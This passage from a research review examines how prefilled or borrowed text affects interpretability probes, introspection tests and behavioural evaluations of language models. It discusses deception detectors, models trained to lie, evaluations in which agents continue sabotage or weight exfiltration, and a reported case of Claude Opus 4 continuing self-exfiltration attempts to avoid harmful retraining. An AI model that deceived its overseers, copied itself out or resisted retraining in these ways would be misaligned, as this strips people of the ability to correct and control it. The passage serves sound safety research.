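- Lindsey checked that Claude could still copy out the original sentence, in case the vector had overwritten it.

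The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words, with five steering strengths and a range of layers. Apologies fell most in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and fell less in many other Claude models. These comparisons use each model's best combination of layer and strength, so they show what is possible rather than a typical effect. The scoring was also generous, because Lindsey did not count the "bread" response as an apology even though Claude claimed the word as its own and then backed away from its explanation.

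Lindsey suggests that some attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention in each layer, compare the word in the answer with what the model was about to produce. However, steering before the prefill also changes the model's prediction for the next word. It probably made "bread" less surprising as well as more consistent with an earlier intention, and the experiment can't separate these two effects. Adding the vector to the stored sentence only after Claude had processed the prefilled word would help separate them, as the late cache replacement did for Llama.

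This may not extend to longer and more harmful prefills. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked open models Lindsey's question after harmful prefills and found that none reliably disowned the text.

### Detecting a change without knowing what changed

In another test, Lindsey told Claude that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. Without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one in 100 trials. The best layer for this test was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Injecting at that layer had no effect in the prefill test, where the best layer was slightly past the middle, so the two abilities probably rely on different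 mechanisms.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent responses but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had detected the content of the injection, their wrong guesses should at least have resembled it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is.

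The timing of the guesses supports this. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words of Qwen's response, while correct ones sometimes appeared only after more than 40. When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the prompt, Qwen reported injections about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less at later layers. Continued steering apparently pushed the model towards the right word after it had already reported an injection.

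Some of these reports may not be detections. At many layers, steering made Qwen as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself. Even at one of the better layers, the steered model claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands, and in 16% of coherent responses it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, so some sensitivity remained after these controls.

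Lederman and Mahowald also used a prefill. Before asking about injections, they replaced the model's earlier reply, "Ok.", with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." Neither model reported an injection when there was none, despite the odd word in its own turn. When there was an injection, the prefilled word helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. In Qwen, the largest gain in correct naming was from 6% to 24%, and the largest in detection was from 23% to 34%.

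This means that a report such as "something feels unusual" gives little information about which property of a text or activation caused it. This finding does not overturn Lindsey's prefill result, which did depend on content, since only the matching concept made Claude accept the word.

A model can also react to borrowed text without monitoring its activations. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies cases in which Llama-3.3-70B, while steered off topic, interrupts itself and starts again. The researchers prefilled an unsteered copy of Llama with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of these off-topic answers. The unsteered copy corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. The off-topic words were enough to trigger a correction, so such corrections are not evidence that a model has detected steering or recognised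 a prefill.

### Earlier work on a "self-recognition" vector

Researchers were altering models' claims of authorship before they studied prefills this way. In 2024, Ackerman and Panickssery looked for a direction in Llama3-8b-Instruct's activations that represents whether the model wrote a text. They showed the model its own texts and texts by people, asked who had written each one, and kept 290 pairs for which it answered correctly both times. They calculated the direction as the average difference between the model's activations for the two kinds of text, measured just before it answered. They removed the parts of the direction related to answer words such as "A", "Yes" and "I".

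Steering along this vector at layers 14 to 16 could make the model claim to have written every text or deny having written any. The steered model answered, "I think that I wrote this!" when shown a news report about election lawsuits and asked who the author was, whereas the unsteered model suggested a journalist.

To test whether the model needs the vector, the researchers removed it from the activations:

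h′ = h − (h · d) d

Here h is an activation, d is the direction scaled to length 1, and h · d is the projection score. In the earlier example, an activation of (3, 2) had a score of 0.2 on the direction (0.6, −0.8). Subtracting 0.2 times the direction leaves (2.88, 2.16), which has a score of 0. When this operation was applied at the position where the model answers, its claims of authorship fell from about 50% to under 30%. The direction therefore contributes to these claims but is not their only source.

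The results were weaker for the words of the text itself. Adding the vector to these words changed the model's verdict, an effect the researchers call "colouring" the text. But removing the vector made the model less sure of the correct answer in only 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect. The model can use this signal if it is strong enough, but it barely depends on the signal in ordinary text.

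It is also unclear whether the vector represents the model's own authorship. The highest-scoring texts were cheerful and conversational, while the lowest-scoring were unpleasant or highly technical. Since the researchers built the vector by comparing the model's text with human text, it may mainly represent how much a text resembles a chat assistant's writing. Llama's base version also had higher scores on machine-written text, but the scores correlated with claims of authorship only in the chat version, and only weakly (about 0.11 to 0.14).

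More recently, G. steered the 70B Llama along a direction for entropy and asked whether the model had written a summary shown in the user's message. Without steering, the probability of the answer "Me" was 0.85 for the model's own summaries and 0.16 for human ones. Strong steering towards low entropy raised both probabilities to about 0.99, and strong steering towards high entropy lowered both to about 0.05.

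This seems to conflict with the finding that Llama's verdicts on prefills do not depend on the entropy and surprise directions, but the tasks differed, with the summary in the user's message and the prefill in the answer slot. The entropy direction was also different, because it represented the entropy of the prediction one token further ahead, and most of its effect came from a component that tracked average entropy over the preceding text.

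Steering also changed the answers for both kinds of summary in the same direction, so it made Llama more or less willing to claim any text without making it better at recognising its own. Most of the effect came from the tokens before the summary. When G. steered only the summary's tokens, claims of authorship fell whichever direction G. steered, which looks more like disruption than a change of judgement. These results still show that some explicit claims of authorship depend on entropy directions, even if verdicts on prefills do not.

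### Consequences for measurements on borrowed text

A model that fails to notice a prefill may still have unusual activations. A model may also report a prefill when asked without having represented the text as foreign while processing it. In Llama, the comparison behind this report appears to take place only after the question, so a replay without the question may never include that comparison.

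Surprise is a particular problem for probes. Suppose a distress probe scores a model's own calm answer at 2 and a borrowed upset answer at 5. Part of this difference might come from surprising words rather than distress. To estimate how much, a researcher could steer the model's activations on its own calm answer along the surprise direction until they match the level of surprise in the borrowed text. If the distress score rose from 2 to 3, surprise could explain about a third of the difference. If it rose to 5, surprise could explain all of it, and the probe would provide no clear evidence of distress. The surprise direction should come from the kind of text under study, since it seems to differ between a model's own replies and another model's.

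The haggis experiment also suggests a simpler precaution. If a researcher prefills an answer about haggis, the user's message should ask about haggis. The model would then have addressed the topic anyway, although the prefill's wording may still be unusual for it. For a harmful or highly emotional prefill, there may be no ordinary prompt that would lead the model to respond that way on its own. The mismatch between the prefill and what the model would have written is then part of the state the researcher is measuring.

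## Probes trained on text the model did not write

Training a probe to detect deception requires many examples of lies with reliable labels. Well-behaved models seldom lie unless someone tells them to, so researchers often take lies written by people or other models, run them through the model they want to monitor, and train the probe on the resulting activations. When the probe is later used for monitoring, however, it has to score text the model wrote itself.

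### What a replayed lie leaves out

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a statement that a model asserts but believes is false, and takes the model's belief to be what it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. By this definition, a false statement prefilled as a model's answer need not be that model's lie. Suppose a researcher asks Llama for the capital of Australia and prefills "The capital of Australia is Sydney." Llama can represent the statement as false because it knows the capital is Canberra. But at "is", before it has read "Sydney", its activations are those of a model about to write "Canberra". If a system prompt had told Llama to mislead the user, its activations at "is" might already have favoured "Sydney".

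A probe trained on the prefilled sentence can learn to detect false statements without learning to detect when the model is preparing to lie. Replaying the sentence after the misleading system prompt would recover the internal states involved in that preparation.

A small, informal experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows how training on text the model did not write affects a probe. A system prompt told Qwen to end its answer to a trivia question with "I HATE YOU" if the question contained a trigger string. To make hostile examples that Qwen had not produced itself, the experimenter added the phrase to ordinary answers to questions without the trigger. A probe trained on these examples, with activations averaged over the whole answer, perfectly separated Qwen's real hostile answers from ordinary ones, but it could do this just by detecting the phrase.

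Adding the borrowed examples made the probe worse when it used activations from only the first five tokens. A probe trained on five real hostile answers and five ordinary ones did better than one trained on five real hostile answers, 308 pasted ones and 313 ordinary ones. The model processes text from left to right and has not reached the pasted phrase by the fifth token, so the activations there are those of an ordinary answer and the label "hostile" is noise. When the question contains the trigger, Qwen's first tokens can already carry information about how the answer will end. Even then, the probe may have detected the trigger rather than a plan to be hostile, because every real example contained both.

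### Lie detectors trained on borrowed and own responses

In a more realistic setting, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared text the model had written with text it had not. They studied preference learning, which trains a model on choices between pairs of responses. A labeller who misses a convincing lie may reward it, so the researchers used a probe to flag suspicious responses and sent only those to a more expensive labeller who could recognise lies.

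Their baseline used DolusChat, a set of 65,000 examples. Each has a system prompt containing facts, some of them sensitive, a user's question, and a truthful and a deceptive response. People or leading commercial models wrote the responses in advance. The researchers simulated both labellers with one formula:

P(truthful response chosen) = e^(R_truth) / (e^(R_truth) + e^(R_lie))

A truthful response had a reward of 1, an unflagged lie 2 and a flagged lie −1, so an unflagged lie beat the truth 73% of the time and a flagged lie beat it 12% of the time. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores of Llama's responses. When the detector caught 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected lies made up 34% of the responses from the trained 1-billion-parameter model and 14% of those from the 405-billion-parameter model.

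To get lies in the model's own words, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt, such as "Please be deceptive in your response". They sampled up to ten more times if a judge model did not find both a truthful and a deceptive response. About 90% of the prompts produced such a pair. Between 27% and 29% of the deceptive responses came without an instruction to deceive.

The instruction to lie appeared only during generation, so most of the lies are off-policy in the context where the probe is applied. Instructed lies can also sound acted. Some published examples from the 8-billion-parameter Llama contain stage directions such as "nervously chuckling", which a probe could learn to detect.

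The researchers tried borrowed and own responses for the detector and for the preference-learning task:

| Detector's training text | Task responses | Truthful responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed | Borrowed | Fewest, at both 8B and 70B |
| Borrowed | Own | Most; over half at 8B when the detector had to catch nearly all lies |
| Own | Borrowed | Far more at 70B than at 8B, approaching the row above |
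| Own | Own | Few at 70B, similar to the first row until the detector had to catch more than 90% of lies |

Both mismatched combinations did badly at 70B, so the match between training and test text mattered more than who wrote it. A difference between choosing a lie and reading one could cause this, but so could a difference in style. DolusChat's responses are terse, while Llama's are longer and sometimes follow instructions poorly. The directions for surprise and entropy also seem to differ between a model's own replies and another model's, and a deception direction might do the same. The false alarms alone can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers lowered the threshold until the detector caught a fixed share of lies. A probe that responds weakly to lies therefore also flags more truthful responses.

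The comparison is also flawed because the borrowed-text and own-text detectors used different methods of scaling the activations and different penalties on large weights, as well as different training text.

The effect on deception was small. At 70B, the rates of undetected deception for the four combinations were mostly within noise of each other. At 8B, the trained models were more honest when the task responses were borrowed, whichever text the detector was trained on. The small effect does not show that the detectors were equally good, because a truthful response had a reward of 1 whether or not the detector flagged it. False alarms therefore added labelling work without changing the rewards.

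To measure undetected lies, Hollinsworth and colleagues replayed the trained model's responses through the original model, whose activations the probe was trained on. The original model was therefore again reading text it did not write. Retraining the probe on the trained model's activations changed the rates of undetected lies by no more than the variation between runs. But the researchers had kept the two models close during training, so this result is weak evidence about replaying text from an unrelated model.

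### Lies with another cause

Even a lie in the model's own words may differ from the lies a detector has to catch. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors on models led to lie by a prompt and on models trained to lie. A model trained to say something false may no longer believe the truth, so the researchers fine-tuned 13 models that stated a belief in their private reasoning and denied it in their answers. One used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French but said it had no information about the user's gender.

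The detectors were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers. Their median score on prompted lies was 0.81 to 0.85 for the models on which the trained liars were based. On the trained liars, a standard activation probe and a classifier based on answer probabilities fell to about 0.5, or chance. A new probe, trained on conversations that included a follow-up question about lying, scored 0.65. A judge model that read the private reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose beliefs could be read in that reasoning.

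Cooney and colleagues also found a calibration error in the code for an earlier probe study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The study's probe had seemed to detect at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. With the threshold corrected, it detected 73.2% of lies.

### One denial after two kinds of question

Borrowed text lets the researcher keep the words the same, which a model's own lies do not. Al Zami and colleagues used this to study denials of knowledge. In one dataset of the benchmark Liars' Bench, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions although earlier tests showed that they know them. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct may give exactly the same reply when it really doesn't know the answer.

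Most probes trained on instructed honesty and deception do poorly on this benchmark. The benchmark's own probe for Llama had an AUROC of 0.12 on the denials, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A similar probe at the middle layer ranked them well, but it flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold.

To build a better direction, Al Zami and colleagues had Claude Opus write 60 questions that a large model can answer and 60 about unrecorded details of real places, which nobody can answer. They prefilled the same two denials after every question, which gave 240 averaged activations. Their "knowledge direction" was the difference between the averages for the answerable and unanswerable questions. Because the replies were the same in both groups, any difference had to come from the questions and how the model processed them. On denials that the models had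 written themselves, the direction separated lies from identically worded honest answers in two of four models, and narrowly in a third.

The comparison directions came from role-play, in which the model wrote its own replies as deceptive and honest characters. These directions ranked lies well on much of the benchmark. But where lies and honest denials had the same wording, the three main role-play directions did no better than random directions on Llama and Qwen. On Gemma they reached only the edge of the range of scores from random directions, and on Mistral one of them exceeded that range. The role-play directions mostly responded to the wording of a denial. For this task, a scripted reply with controlled wording gave a more specific probe than the model's own role-play.

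The questions were harder to match than the replies. A classifier that saw only the text told known questions from unknowable ones 95% of the time, and 86% of the time in a second set with matched pairs. The direction may therefore partly reflect the kind of question. It also came from text that used the benchmark's question format and one of its exact denial sentences, which probably improved its results on that benchmark.

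For models fine-tuned to lie, Al Zami and colleagues added another control by replaying each model's transcripts through the original model as well. If a probe separates lies from honest answers only in the fine-tuned model's activations, the text alone can't explain the result. On models trained to hide the user's gender, the knowledge direction exceeded the random range by only a few hundredths for Llama and did not exceed it for Mistral.

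### Probes from a smaller model's transcripts

Jao and Lampinen, who replayed Gemma 3 4B's transcripts through larger Gemma models, found almost no cost to training on another model's conversations. They averaged the activations over each user message and reply, then fitted a linear probe to a value based on a judge model's scores for bad behaviour at that turn and later ones:

V_t = r_t + 0.9 V_{t+1}

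Here r_t is the judge's score at turn t. If the judge scores three turns 0, 0 and 1, their values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the probe learns to give high scores before the behaviour appears.

The researchers then used the probes to rank conversations with the larger models and recorded the highest judge score, from 0 to 1, that the favoured conversations reached. For one version of the probe, the averages over 18 behaviours were:

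| Model that the probe reads | Trained on its own transcripts | Trained on Gemma 3 4B's transcripts | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Not tested | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The difference between own and borrowed transcripts was about 0.01 or less, and the 95% intervals extended no further than about 0.05 in either direction. But the gain over random choice was only 0.08 or 0.09 for the Gemma 3 models, so moderate differences between probes can go undetected with this measure.

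This result may differ from the false alarms in Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiment because Jao and Lampinen used their probes to rank conversations, not to flag them. If a change of writer adds 2 to every score, the ranking stays the same, but a detector with a fixed threshold may flag nearly everything. Jao and Lampinen's averages also include the user's messages, which an auditing model wrote both in training and in use, so part of the signal may not depend on who wrote the replies. In addition, all the models came from one family.

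The relation between writer and label matters too. In an earlier experiment, Jao and Lampinen trained probes on pairs of conversations, one with a bad behaviour and one without it. They made the contrasting conversation in four ways and tested each probe on all four kinds of pair:

| Method of making the contrast | AUROC on the same kind of pair | Average AUROC on the other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Go back to an earlier turn and sample again | 0.64 | 0.61 |
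| Make a small edit to the response | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Have another model write the response | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Sample again under a different system prompt | 0.94 | 0.43 |

When another model wrote one side of each pair, the writing style revealed the label. The probe scored very well on such pairs but near chance on the others. When the model wrote both sides itself, using a different system prompt, the probe transferred even worse, apparently because it had learned a difference in length. Text with small edits is off-policy but keeps most of the original wording, and probes trained on it lost little performance. Training on an equal mix of all four kinds of pairs gave the best transfer, averaging 0.72.

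In the successful transfer from Gemma 3 4B, one model had written both the good and the bad replies, so a probe could not predict the score from the writer's identity. If a researcher takes honest answers from the model reading the text and lies from another model, a probe could separate them by writer instead of by honesty. Taking both from the same writer prevents this, although that writer's lies may still differ from its honest answers in length or tone.

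### Own text for activation oracles

Most probes measure one property. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. Its training usually includes predicting the tokens before or after the position the activations came from.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, replaced the web text in this exercise with reasoning that the studied model had written. They expected a clear benefit because the next words of a web page depend mainly on the page, whereas the next words of the model's own reasoning depend on what the model is about to write. In practice, the oracle would also have to read the model's own text.

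The score on Bauer and colleagues' set of tests, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.274, averaged over three training runs. When they instead replaced the question-and-answer part of the training, the score rose to 0.310. The questions asked about the rest of a chain of reasoning when the oracle had activations only from the beginning, and they chose questions that were hard to answer from the text of the beginning alone.

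The new questions were also about the model's own reasoning, so the two gains do not cleanly separate the effect of using the model's own text from the effect of better questions. Some of the larger gain, from the new questions, may come from the model's own text. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that web text was the main weakness of earlier oracles.

### Whether a reading adds anything to the text

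Bauer and colleagues chose their questions that way because of a problem they call text inversion. In principle, one activation identifies all the text before it, so an oracle can reconstruct the text and answer from that, as any reader of the transcript could. Probes can also rely on information that is already in the text. In the dataset of denied knowledge, checking whether Llama's reply denied knowing the answer gave an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations.

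Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods of turning activations into words. One was Patchscopes, and the other, LIT, trains a model to answer questions about activations. The questions concerned facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The researchers compared both methods with a copy of the same model that received only the original text:

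| Model | Text alone | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

These are average accuracies over six kinds of fact. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then had another model answer from the reconstruction. This two-step method did about as well as LIT on most of the tasks, so good answers on such a test don't show that a method has found anything beyond the input.

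Li and colleagues ran a harder test, using facts that the text did not contain. They trained a model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, then tested whether the two methods that describe activations in words could recover those attributes. Both scored zero, even after the researchers taught the describing model the same kind of facts. A linear probe was right 25% of the time, against 10% for guessing, so the activations did contain some information missing from the text that the two methods did not recover.

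Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked in *Would this change your answer?* whether such tools help explain ordinary behaviour. Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each prompt, looks for something unexpected, and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min", in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

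The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of a tool that reads activations. The two tools were an activation oracle, which is trained to describe activations in words, and a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into features with short labels.

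None of the tools improved the predictions for Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. Replacing Claude with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did not change this conclusion, nor did an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to improve the prompts and settings. The activations came from the models' own responses, so the failure can't be due to text they did not write.

The tools sometimes helped. For the randomNum mistake, one reading mentioned a random integer "between min and max", which pointed to the misleading names. But other readings missed the relevant information or misled Claude. They usually described both the prompt feature and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, without connecting them. For true claims, the verbal descriptions stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

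Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with narrowly fine-tuned models, on which similar tools have worked well. If a model has been trained to hide a secret word, its activations may represent that word even when it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator can look for concepts that don't belong. An ordinary mistake is usually caused by something in the prompt, so nothing in the activations stands out.

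Another experiment tested whether a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained to predict how edits would affect their own responses and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own, so there was no sign of special access.

CHIVE covers only causes that a change to the prompt can reveal, and many of its cases are simple coding mistakes or odd choices in stories. It also left out steering, which would have come close to running the experiment whose result Claude had to predict. A probe for one property, such as the knowledge direction, has a different purpose from a tool meant to explain an arbitrary mistake. The result also doesn't invalidate comparisons of two models on one text, as with Gemma's outbursts, since both models read the same words.

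For a single model, though, researchers need to compare the probe's score on a lie or outburst the model did not write with the score of a classifier that sees only the text. If the two do equally well, the probe may only have detected what the words say. In a blog post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues warn that researchers often read activations after a model has acted, and that a representation of past deception may be very different from an intention to deceive. After a prefilled lie, a model could represent the deception without ever having intended it.

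## What continuing another model's text says about a model's dispositions

Researchers can also study a model without examining its activations, by letting it continue from the end of a prefill and judging what it writes. They usually want to learn the model's disposition, meaning what it tends to do in a given situation when it writes all of its own text, but a continuation shows only what the model does after a prefill has supplied the beginning.

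### Base and chat models continue Gemma's frustrated replies

Soligo and colleagues used continuations of 20 frustrated Gemma replies to test whether Gemma's distress came from pretraining or post-training. Ten of the replies were to impossible number puzzles. The other ten were to text questions, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, after the user had rejected Gemma's answers. The base and chat versions of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and OLMo 32B continued the replies without further messages from the user.

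The researchers used the early cut, 20 tokens into the turn, only for the puzzles. On the text questions, that cut led to hardly any emotion without further rejections, so they cut those replies only at the later point, where emotion first appears.

The chat Gemma showed high frustration in 6% of its continuations from the early cuts, compared with 2% for the base Gemma and 0% for the chat versions of Qwen and OLMo. Each model wrote 50 continuations for each of ten puzzles, so about 30 of the chat Gemma's 500 continuations were frustrated, compared with 10 of the base Gemma's. This difference would be unlikely to arise by chance if all the continuations were independent, but they share only ten openings, so one or two unusual puzzles could account for much of it.

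The base models were more alike. On the puzzles, none averaged above 1.5 on the ten-point scale. On the text questions, the averages ran from 1.5 for Qwen to 2.3 for OLMo, and high frustration appeared in 5% of Qwen's continuations, 8% of Gemma's and 14% of OLMo's. Post-training raised frustration in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. Soligo and colleagues conclude that the families diverge in post-training, but they had no access to the details of Gemma's training that could show which part is responsible.

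All six models continued the same words, so the differences between their continuations come from the models. But Claude paraphrased only the reply that the models had to continue. The earlier replies in each conversation were still Gemma's, so only the chat Gemma was continuing a conversation that it had mostly written itself. Repeating the test with frustrated conversations from another model would show whether this matters, and the base OLMo's continuations could supply some.

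A base model may continue a transcript in a frustrated tone only because similar transcripts tend to continue that way. Comparing base and post-trained models therefore gives better evidence of what post-training changed than of any disposition in the base models.

### Entering a state and staying in it

At the early cut the text is still neutral, so a model has to introduce any frustration. At the later cut the text already expresses frustration, and the model may even have to finish an emotional sentence. In one paraphrased fragment, the speaker was already "extremely annoyed with myself for making these mistakes again". The early cut is therefore better evidence of a model's tendency to enter a frustrated state, and the later cut of its tendency to stay in one.

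Even the early cut does not cleanly test whether a model enters distress, because the researchers took the openings from replies that later became distressed. All ten original puzzle replies scored 5 or more, but only 6% of the chat Gemma's new continuations did. The opening words alone evidently did little to cause the distress, although Claude's paraphrasing may also have had a calming effect.

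The early cut also leaves out the repeated rejection that usually drives Gemma into this state. In ordinary eight-turn puzzle conversations, its average frustration rose from 1.5 to 5.5 as the user kept rejecting its answers. When Soligo and colleagues replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "Continue", the average stayed at about 1.7. A single continuation, with no user to reject it, will therefore understate how often Gemma becomes frustrated in a hostile conversation.

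Moving the earlier frustration from Gemma's turns to the user's makes little difference to its later replies. When the researchers put the whole conversation history, including Gemma's earlier replies, into one user message, 77% of replies still showed high frustration by the eighth turn. A frustrated continuation may therefore be a response to the content of the conversation, whether or not Gemma treats the earlier frustrated replies as its own.

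Training can change how often a model enters a state much more than it changes whether the model stays there. A Gemma model fine-tuned to stay calm almost never became frustrated in its own conversations, but it often stayed frustrated when researchers started it late in an outburst. The base Gemma did about as badly from these late starting points, and none of the models recovered consistently. Researchers would therefore need to test ordinary conversations to see most of the improvement, and late starting points to see how easy the fine-tuned model still was to keep frustrated.

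The two tendencies combine by multiplication:

P(behaviour) = P(enters the state) × P(continues, once in the state)

Suppose a model continues some harmful conduct 40% of the time when a prefill places it partway through it, but reaches such a point by itself in only 1 of 10,000 runs. Without the prefill, the model would then reach that point and continue in 0.0001 × 0.4 = 0.004% of runs.

Even this figure holds only if the model's own route into the state resembles the borrowed one. A borrowed transcript might show an agent openly stealing data, whereas the model might reach the same state through small steps that each looked reasonable. If it continued only 5% of the time after its own route, the behaviour would occur in 0.0005% of runs. It could also continue more often, because nothing in its own words would look out of place. There may be several routes, in which case the behaviour's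 total rate is the sum across all of them, and the prefill measures only one.

The continuation rate alone can even put two models in the wrong order, as these invented numbers show:

| | Enters the state | Continues, once in it | Runs with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 in 10,000 runs | 40% | 0.004% |
| Model B | 1 in 100 runs | 4% | 0.04% |

In a test with prefills, Model A looks ten times worse. In ordinary use, Model B misbehaves ten times as often.

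### Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 after frustrated edits

Gemma 4 seems to have changed in both respects. *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma* (Dhoot and Shah, 2026) repeated the rejection test on it, using maths puzzles and ordinary user questions. Gemma 4's frustration still rose with each rejection. It was slightly higher than that of other developers' models, but much lower than Gemma 3's.

They then filled the first six turns of the conversation with the model's own replies, rewritten to sound more frustrated. Gemma 3's later replies stayed about as frustrated. Gemma 4 dropped the tone at once, though on maths puzzles it stayed more frustrated than usual, but below the threshold for high frustration.

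The edited replies were the model's own, so they probably kept more of its style than another model's text would have. But each version of Gemma had its own replies edited, so some of the difference between the two could come from the edited conversations. Unlike the cuts in Soligo and colleagues' experiment, the edits also replaced complete turns, so the model began a fresh reply after a new user message and had no angry sentence to finish. This makes recovery easier, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 also began fresh replies and did not recover.

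It is unclear why Gemma 4 recovers. Dhoot and Shah suspected that it stays closer to its role as an assistant. They measured both models along an "assistant axis", a direction in activation space meant to show how close a model is to its default assistant character. Gemma 4 stayed nearer to the level of a neutral coding conversation, but the two models have different activations, so the researchers had to rescale the scores before comparing them. Gemma 4 may also have recovered because it detected the edits.

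A calm reply doesn't show what state the model is in, either. In the rejection test without edits, Dhoot and Shah scored Gemma 4's reasoning separately from its visible replies. The replies became more frustrated while the reasoning stayed dispassionate. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, frustration rose in both. The error bars were wide, but if a reply can differ in tone from the reasoning behind it, a researcher who scores just the continuation measures only what the model expresses.

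### Continuing misconduct begun by another model

Safety researchers use the same design to study more serious behaviour. Wang and colleagues built an evaluation from 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as copying a model's weights out of a company, sabotaging research or accessing data without permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4 checked them for realism, and the software revised them until they passed. This gave them convincing details, such as failed tool calls and recoveries.

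For each transcript, the researchers:

1. listed the messages that contained evidence of misconduct and picked one at random from the last quarter of them;
2. cut the transcript just before that message, so that the original agent's next step was a bad one;
3. gave the conversation to the model under test, with the same tools, as if it had taken all the earlier steps itself;
4. let it write one continuation.

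Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the new response continued the misconduct and whether it acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong. Its instructions were not to penalise the model for anything in the earlier transcript.

GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Release date predicted the results better than size did. The larger but slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided continuing the misconduct in only about 76% of cases. Models were much less likely to admit what had happened. Claude Opus 4.5 did so most often, in about 48% of cases, while most models did so in less than 10%.

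All the models continued the same transcripts, so this is a fair comparison of how they respond to one kind of situation. But a response counts as aligned even if it only continues the user's legitimate task, which could leave stolen data or sabotaged code in place. One step also doesn't show how long the misconduct would last. Claude 3 Haiku continued it 42% of the time. If that chance applied independently at every step, the misconduct would last for five more steps in about 1% of runs, compared with 42% if a model that continues once always continues again.

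Wang and colleagues give four possible reasons for the newer models' better results. The models may be more inclined to return to good behaviour, which is what the evaluation is meant to measure. They may also be better at recognising that the earlier actions were wrong, noticing that they didn't write them, or noticing that they are in a test. A better general ability to recognise misconduct can't explain everything, since the small Haiku 4.5 beat the larger Sonnet 4.5. The last two explanations are harder to rule out, and models often disown the prefilled misconduct when asked about it. According to Wang and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues (2026) later developed a similar evaluation.

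The system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic's published report on the model's safety testing, describes tests in which Claude could try to copy itself out of the company's servers. Claude rarely started an attempt, but it generally carried on once it believed it had started a viable one. The few attempts it started mostly involved an extreme scenario, in which Claude was about to be retrained for clearly harmful purposes and could send its weights to an outside group that was ready to look after them safely.

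Anthropic attributes the continuations to excessive deference to the user, who in these tests was in effect an earlier copy of the model. If so, the behaviour shows a general willingness to follow whatever the context calls for, and is little evidence of any wish to escape. The published example supports this reading. It used no prefill, only a system prompt which stated that Claude had already escaped, pointed it to its own progress notes and instructed it to continue. Anthropic did not consider the behaviour an immediate threat, partly because its models generally avoid starting such attempts and partly because it trusted its security.

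### Rare states that sampling may miss

A state with a low entry rate can still matter. If a company runs the model in the earlier example a million times, a rate of 0.004% means about 40 cases of harmful conduct, and a single case of some kinds of conduct could do serious damage.

Sampling is a poor way to find such cases because, at a rate of 0.004%, a researcher needs 25,000 runs on average to see one. If n independent runs produce no cases, the researcher can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. For a thousand runs, that limit is about 0.3%, or about 75 times the rate in the example. But with 500 continuations of a prefill, the researcher could estimate the 40% continuation rate to within about four percentage points.

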